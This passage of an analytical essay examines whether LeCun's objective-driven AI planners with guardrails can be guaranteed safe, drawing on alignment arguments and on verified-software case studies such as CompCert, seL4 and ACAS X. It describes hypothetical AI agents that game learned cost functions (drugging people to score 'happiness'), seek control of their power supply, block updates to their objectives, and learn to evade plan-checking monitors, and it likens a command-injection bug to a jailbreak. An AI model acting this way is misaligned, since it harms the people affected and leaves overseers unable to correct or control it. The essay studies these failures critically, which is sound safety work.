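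A constraint on the person's position avoids this if the model keeps track of people who are out of view. LeCun's design includes a memory for that purpose. But a model trained to predict future observations may learn only what the camera will show. V-JEPA 2's planner, for example, picks actions to match the representation of a goal picture. In principle, a printed photograph of the cup in the right place might score as well as putting the cup there.

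Steve Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI good motives, describes a similar failure in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. In his example, developers train a network to recognise happy people and build it into an AI's objective. The AI discovers that films of happy people also score well, so it starts making films. As it adjusts the settings, it finds odd textures that score better than any real person.

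High accuracy in tests doesn't rule out such inputs. Cross and colleagues model the world as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and human values as a continuous function of them. They prove that however small an error the developers allow, and however rarely they allow a larger one, some scoring function passes the test but still leads a strong enough optimiser to the worst possible state. They construct this function by copying the true values and adding a spike at the worst state. The spike gives that state the highest score and can be too narrow for the test to detect.

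They admit that this function isn't very natural, and the theorem doesn't establish how often training would produce one. But the result means an accuracy figure alone can't establish premise 3.

### Can anyone write the intrinsic cost?

Byrnes mainly criticizes the intrinsic cost in LeCun's 2022 design, the fixed module that scores how bad a state is for the agent. LeCun suggests that this module might include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that wants to keep its battery charged, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to get control of its own power supply. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to make the same means useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

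Byrnes argues that removing those drives wouldn't solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even wanting to design a better solar cell gives it a reason to avoid interference.

LeCun also wants drives that make the agent kind, such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant. His paper doesn't say how to program them, so Byrnes fills in a plausible method. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame for joy, praise, pain and human company. The developers train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the cost module. An agent could then get an excellent score by strapping people into beds and giving them endless morphine, so that they praise it in their delirium.

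The network that rates the frames and the critic that estimates future cost are both learned, and both have to work in situations unlike their training data. The planner's search will favour plans that score well because of errors in either one, as it does with errors in the world model. Byrnes concludes that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives us strong reason to expect an agent to be both controllable and capable of human-level scientific research. He thinks the problem may be solvable and encourages LeCun to work on it.

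Hard constraints address part of this, because a rule against restraining people would exclude the plan with the beds however well it scored. LeCun could therefore accept that the intrinsic cost is flawed and rely on the guardrails. But a guardrail against restraint has to detect every form of it that a search might find, including drugs and locked doors. If the guardrail is a learned network, it has the same problem as the network that rated joy.

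Byrnes expects some readers to object that LeCun's paper was only a vision, with every part equally sketchy. He replies that if someone proposed engineering a new intelligent species, we would want to know how it would treat people before doing any other work. That is a good argument about research priorities, but it doesn't show that the problem can't be solved.

### Reading the plan before the robot acts

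An explicit planner does have an advantage when the rules are incomplete, because people can inspect a plan before the robot carries it out. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, argues that explicit planning makes LeCun's design much easier to interpret. The system chooses an action because it predicts that the action will lead to a particular low-cost state, so the choice has a clear causal explanation. If developers can decode the world model's hidden states, they can check plans for catastrophes in advance.

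A person who saw the plan "put boiling water on hall floor, leave" could object even if no rule covered it. The person can catch more than the planner's own check because they compare the plan with S as well as C.

The post's commenters were less optimistic. One pointed out that the world model still consists of learned vectors that people may not understand, and asked how anyone could reliably identify what represents humans in it. The post concedes that a sufficiently powerful agent could learn to predict the safety checks and avoid them. It also assumes that the world model, the cost and the planner remain separate. If developers trained them together, the world model might influence the choice of action in ways the plans would not show.

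People also could not read every plan from a robot that replans every second, because it produces 86,400 a day. They could check only a small sample or the most consequential ones. If a program checks the plans instead, its developers need to give it a definition of harm, and that definition can have gaps too.

The post therefore expects safety work to resemble work on self-driving cars, with a lot of simulation, testing and redundancy. It suggests a rule of thumb from computer systems, that each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much. Going from 99 to 99.999 per cent would then cost a thousand times as much, and no number of extra nines would reach 100 per cent.

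### Repairing the rules

In the 2019 debate, LeCun agreed that "designing good objectives is hard" and said there would be mistakes, as there were with early jetliners that lost their wings. His answer was to add new terms to the objective when unforeseen behaviour appears. He argued that people already do this to one another through education and law, and that it should be easier with machines because engineers can change their objectives directly.

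He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his own point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, because engineers did repair the objective, but only after it had been running on a huge scale.

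A repair can also create a new problem. *Why Agent Foundations?* retells the story of a Soviet factory that was told to produce as many nails as possible, so it made tiny, useless ones. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. Using both targets would have been better, but neither requires a nail to hold two pieces of wood together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which repeatedly correcting the proxy succeeds. The robot must be efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises one in the proxy. People must put the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy and update it before the world has changed too much. The robot must also not interfere with the updates. Under these conditions, every round improves the true value until the attributes that matter most are about equally important. In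 the recommender example, the designers would have to step in when all four attributes reached 5. Without the efficiency assumption, switching the robot off immediately has the best worst-case outcome.

They also consider a robot that keeps every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the recommender example this leaves nothing to gain, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. It is also hard to tell a robot to preserve things that nobody has listed.

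The condition about interference raises the same problem as Russell's coffee robot. If a planner predicts that engineers will add a rule that makes its task harder, it has the same reason to prevent the update as the robot had to press the button. In his 2022 paper, LeCun says that nobody outside the agent should be able to modify the intrinsic cost, whereas in 2019 he relied on engineers being able to change it. These positions are consistent if engineers can change the cost between versions but not while the agent is running. The designers would then also need a constraint that protects the update process, and that constraint would have to be correct from the start.

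LeCun can say that harm is impossible only if the rules are right before the system runs. Learning from failures in use can't support that claim, because each failure is a case of the harm he says can't happen. Repairs can support the weaker claim that such failures become rarer, but only if gaps first show up as mishaps that people notice and survive, and if repairs close more gaps than they open. Both conditions are plausible for a coffee robot. In a narrow enough setting, designers may even be able to list every danger, as with the lunar rover and its two irreversible operations.

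To refute "impossible", Russell and Byrnes need only one harmful state that the rules allow and the planner can reach. A general-purpose assistant would very likely have at least one. To show that disaster is likely, they would also need to show that the gaps allow serious harm and that the search finds them before the engineers do. The theorems don't establish this for real systems. Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on the article that started the debate, compared the killer coffee robot to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a solution anyone would expect. How often a real search finds such solutions is an empirical question that a toy problem can't settle.

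Bengio suspected that a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the mismatch between machines' objectives and human values was enough for LeCun and Zador but not for Russell.

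## What proofs have delivered in working systems

Premise 7 requires the system to carry out exactly the action the planner outputs. Suppose the coffee robot's planner outputs "move 10 centimetres left", and a move to the right would knock someone over. The planner is a program, so a compiler has to translate it into machine instructions. An operating system runs those instructions alongside other programs and has to keep those programs from overwriting the command. The command may travel as a message to a second computer, which drives the motors. A mistake at any of these points can send the robot to the right, even though the plan was safe.

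Engineers have proved theorems about software at each of these points. Like the theorem about the planner, these depend on assumptions. If the assumptions hold, the program does what its specification requires. Unlike LeCun's general-purpose planner, these programs have been built, and other people have looked hard for faults in them.

### The compiler

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a short function that checked whether 1 is greater than 255. A version of the widely used GCC compiler, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, translated it into instructions that returned true. If a guardrail's distance check were mistranslated this way, it could approve a plan that runs someone over, and a programmer reading the source code would find nothing wrong.

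The researchers wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, to find bugs like this. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault. Generating programs with only one correct output was difficult because the C standard has 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", such as adding two integers whose sum is too large to store. A compiler may do anything with a program that contains one.

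Google's Native Client is a *sandbox*, an environment that should stop a program from affecting anything outside it. Its developers found that routine tidying of their code had introduced undefined behaviour, which led the compiler to turn a safety check into an instruction that did nothing. The compiler was allowed to do this because it may assume that programs contain no undefined behaviour.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's developers had proved that its output behaves as the source program does.

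Six of the wrong-code bugs in CompCert were in its front end, which reads the source code and wasn't covered by the proof. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has a 16-bit field for a number, so the number must be between −32,768 and 32,767. The description left out this limit, and CompCert produced instructions with numbers such as −44,432. The next program in the chain rejected them, so they did no harm. In the planner's terms, premise 1 failed because CompCert's model of the processor was missing a limit, much as the model in Aguilar Martín's experiments was missing a wall.

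None of the bugs that Csmith found in CompCert contradicted its correctness theorem. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs Csmith found were in the middle stage, which rearranges a program to make it faster. It found none of this type in CompCert. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no case in which the development version produced wrong code. This is good evidence that proof works, at least for the programs Csmith could generate. Those programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, which a planner would use for almost every prediction.

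### The operating system

seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that its C code matches a formal specification, and for some processors they extended the proof to the machine instructions, so they no longer have to trust the compiler. The proof excludes whole classes of error, including the buffer overflows that attackers use to inject code, as seL4's *What the Proof Implies* explains. For a robot, the most useful result is that a faulty program can't overwrite the planner's memory unless the kernel's configuration lets it.

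The developers list what they take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main assumptions are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) are correct. They handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
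- No device that can write directly to memory overwrites the kernel.

The last assumption matters for robots because cameras and network cards often write directly to memory. The seL4 developers say that someone must verify the driver for any such device, or put a verified component in front of it. Adding a camera can therefore invalidate the proof even if the kernel is unchanged.

The developers' proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. They know this is false, because the model leaves out timing, and one program might still infer another's secrets from how long operations take. The proof rules out leaks only through the channels in the model, which is less than "secrets don't leak" suggests.

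The developers present the list as a strength because it lets an engineer check a few small, specific things, instead of many thousands of lines of code, before trusting the kernel. The same argument applies to the seven premises of the planner's theorem. But the kernel proof doesn't cover the planner, and the kernel will run a planner even if its world model is wrong.

### Messages between computers

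A warehouse with many robots would probably keep its records on several servers, which have to agree on the current state. Software that keeps servers in agreement is notoriously hard to get right. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and using tools that duplicated network messages, delivered them out of order and made disk operations fail.

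| Where the bugs were | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification or test condition | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The proofs mainly covered the protocol, the rules by which the servers reach agreement. The researchers searched the protocol specifically and found no errors.

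Most bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the network or the disk. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can deliver a message twice. A second copy of an old update could then overwrite a newer one. In a warehouse, "aisle 4 is clear" might replace the later "person in aisle 4", and a planner that relied on the record would start from the wrong state.

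In Verdi, a user could hide a second command inside the name of a data item. The unverified connecting code split the text in the wrong place, and the server ran the hidden command. This is very close to a jailbreak, and it required no fault in the verified protocol. A planner that accepts requests in words will also need unverified code like this, so even a hard constraint may be vulnerable to a request that the software misreads as an instruction from its operator. LeCun blamed faulty barriers for the rogue AI agents of 2026 and called their sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed", according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026).

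The bugs in IronFleet's tools were of a different type. Its build program ran the prover and stopped reading the output after the first message if that message reported no errors. If the prover crashed, the crash message came later, so the build program missed it and marked the code as verified, even if the code asserted something false. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with libraries for a different type of machine. In such a case, the prover hasn't proved a theorem, so the failure is not in a theorem or its premises.

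IronFleet's specification also didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers already knew about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. A hospital that used such a server to dispense medicine might consider it a bug if a duplicated request produced two doses. Premise 3 is at issue here too, since even specialists disagreed about what the specification should contain.

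Proving the protocol correct also leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice. In a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems, only 12 of 555 bugs concerned the protocol, while 230 concerned storage on a single machine and 160 concerned management tools. These counts suggest that a verified core needs a lot of ordinary testing around it, although they don't measure risk, since a protocol bug may do more damage than a bug in a management tool. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. That boundary is usually only a few hundred lines long.

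### An adviser for pilots

Of the four cases, ACAS X, a system for preventing mid-air collisions, has the most in common with LeCun's planner. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to succeed an older system, TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend, not climb or not descend. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, and an optimiser used the model to score all possible advice in each situation. A near collision carries a large penalty, and giving advice carries a small one because it disturbs the pilot. ACAS X therefore has a guardrail cost but no hard constraint.

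Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, approached safety separately from the optimiser. For each piece of advice, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will avoid a near collision. (A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.) They proved with a theorem prover that the regions are correct, on these assumptions:

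- ACAS X knows the position and speed of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within a stated delay, and changes vertical speed at no less than a stated rate.

They then compared the safe regions with the advice in the ACAS X score table for about 648.6 billion situations. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the advice was outside its safe region and some other advice would have been inside. They found 15.6 billion counterexamples, or 2.4 per cent, with a pilot who reacts at once, and 15.2 billion with a three-second delay. The remaining situations are not all safe, because they include those in which no advice has been proved safe.

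In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and approach each other at 180 feet per second, so they pass after about 22 seconds. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second, and the other is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the first aircraft will be about 1,020 feet above the second when they pass. ACAS X advised the pilot not to climb. A pilot who levels off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity gains only another 155 feet. When the aircraft pass, the second is 89 feet above the first one's starting height, so they are 66 feet apart. A major cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, and the developers set about improving the estimate.

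Many of the counterexamples were harmless, because the analysis assumed that the pilot follows the first piece of advice for ever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second. A longer version, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), allowed for one later correction. Between 31.6 million and 898.7 million counterexamples remained, at most 0.14 per cent of the situations, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts and how hard the aircraft may accelerate. In another 11 to 14 billion situations, no advice passed the test, which for a planner with a hard constraint would mean that premise 6 had failed.

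These figures don't measure the risk of flying. Some situations in the table hardly ever occur, and the safe regions are smaller than they need to be, so advice outside them may still be safe. The comparison could also miss dangers, because ACAS X interpolates between the situations in its table and the researchers checked only the table entries. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification.

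The theorem was true, but it applies only to advice inside the safe regions, and the optimiser had sometimes chosen advice outside them because nothing forced it to stay inside. One of the remedies Jeannin and colleagues proposed in 2015 was to check the final advice against the safe regions and replace it if it failed. A planner that searches by random sampling needs the same kind of final check.

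Such a check would still depend on the assumptions about the two aircraft. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer say in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) that earlier analyses severely restricted the other aircraft's manoeuvres, which limited their guarantees in real conditions. The pilot may also not follow the advice. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions and one crew followed the controller. Even perfect TCAS advice to that crew would not have prevented the collision, because premise 7 was false when the crew did not follow it.

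### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to advanced AI. Its authors include Bengio and Russell, who had argued with LeCun about the coffee robot. In the proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The ACAS X study had small-scale versions of all three, with straight-line flight as the world model, the limits that define a near collision as the specification, and a theorem prover as the verifier.

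The proposal is less absolute than its name suggests, because it grades each part by the strength of the assurance it provides. Verification ranges from no checking, through tests and bounds on the probability of harm, to proof. World models range from a trained network that nobody can inspect to models that experts can check against known science. Developers could therefore say how strong their guarantee is, instead of only whether they have one. In 2024 ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, launched the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as programme director.

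In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof concerns a model of the physical world, not the world itself. A programmer can prove things about software because a program and its specification are both made of symbols, but to prove anything about a person standing near a robot, someone has to write a model of the person, and no proof can establish that the model is right. Dickson's objection is correct as applied to the word "guaranteed", and the seL4 developers accept it about their own work when they write that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

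The usual reply is that in a narrow domain a conservative model, one that over-approximates what can happen, may be enough.

ACAS X shows both the appeal and the drawback of this reply. Its safe regions already account for a pilot who does almost anything, within limits on acceleration, before starting to comply. But they also assume that the other aircraft flies straight, which is not conservative. Suppose a designer instead lets the other aircraft change its vertical speed, in either direction, at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity for up to five seconds. After 20 seconds it could be about 700 feet above or below its predicted height, so the pilot would need to be about 800 feet from that height to be sure of passing 100 feet clear.

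If both aircraft start level and head-on, a pilot who waits five seconds and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute gains only about 340 feet in the time available. Starting earlier doesn't help, because the other aircraft could by then be climbing at about 2,400 feet per minute. Since no single piece of advice is provably safe, the designer would have to either let the collision avoidance system, ACAS X, respond to the other aircraft's movements, which makes the proof harder, or find a tighter bound on how aircraft behave near each other.

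Whether a conservative model is good enough depends on how much the other things in the domain can do. An aircraft can't stop or reverse, and air traffic rules keep most other aircraft far away. A household robot has to allow for children, pets and visitors a metre or two away. Dickson's objection doesn't rule out a useful model of a kitchen, but bounds wide enough to cover everything that happens there may leave the robot with few feasible plans.

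### Jet engines

LeCun often compares making AI safe with making jet engines safe. Passengers now cross oceans on two engines and hardly think about it. Engineers achieved this by designing engines, testing them, finding out why some failed, and improving the design over several decades, without first proving a theorem about turbojets. LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way.

This is a sensible account of how most machines became reliable, but reliability gained by trial is different from safety by construction. Some failures have to happen first, as with his plan to repair objectives after mishaps. Trial also leaves a failure rate, such as one failure in so many hours, that never reaches zero.

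LeCun can hold both views if they apply to different premises. CompCert's developers relied on proof for the translation and learned from testing about the parts the proof didn't cover. A planner's developers could likewise prove that it never outputs an infeasible plan, then use trials to improve the world model, the sensors and the motors. But "you can't jailbreak a system like this" would apply only to the proved part, and the reliability of the whole robot would depend on the trials.

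Trials take a long time to establish a very low failure rate. If a machine runs for n hours without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would need about 340 years, and each substantial change to the world model would restart the count.

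Jet engines have two advantages over a planner with a world model. An engine's operating conditions aren't chosen to make it fail, whereas a planner's optimiser and some of its users may search for errors in the model. An airliner can also usually land safely after one engine fails, because the other is unlikely to fail for an unrelated reason on the same flight. A second copy of the same world model provides no such protection, because it will have the same errors, such as a missing wall.
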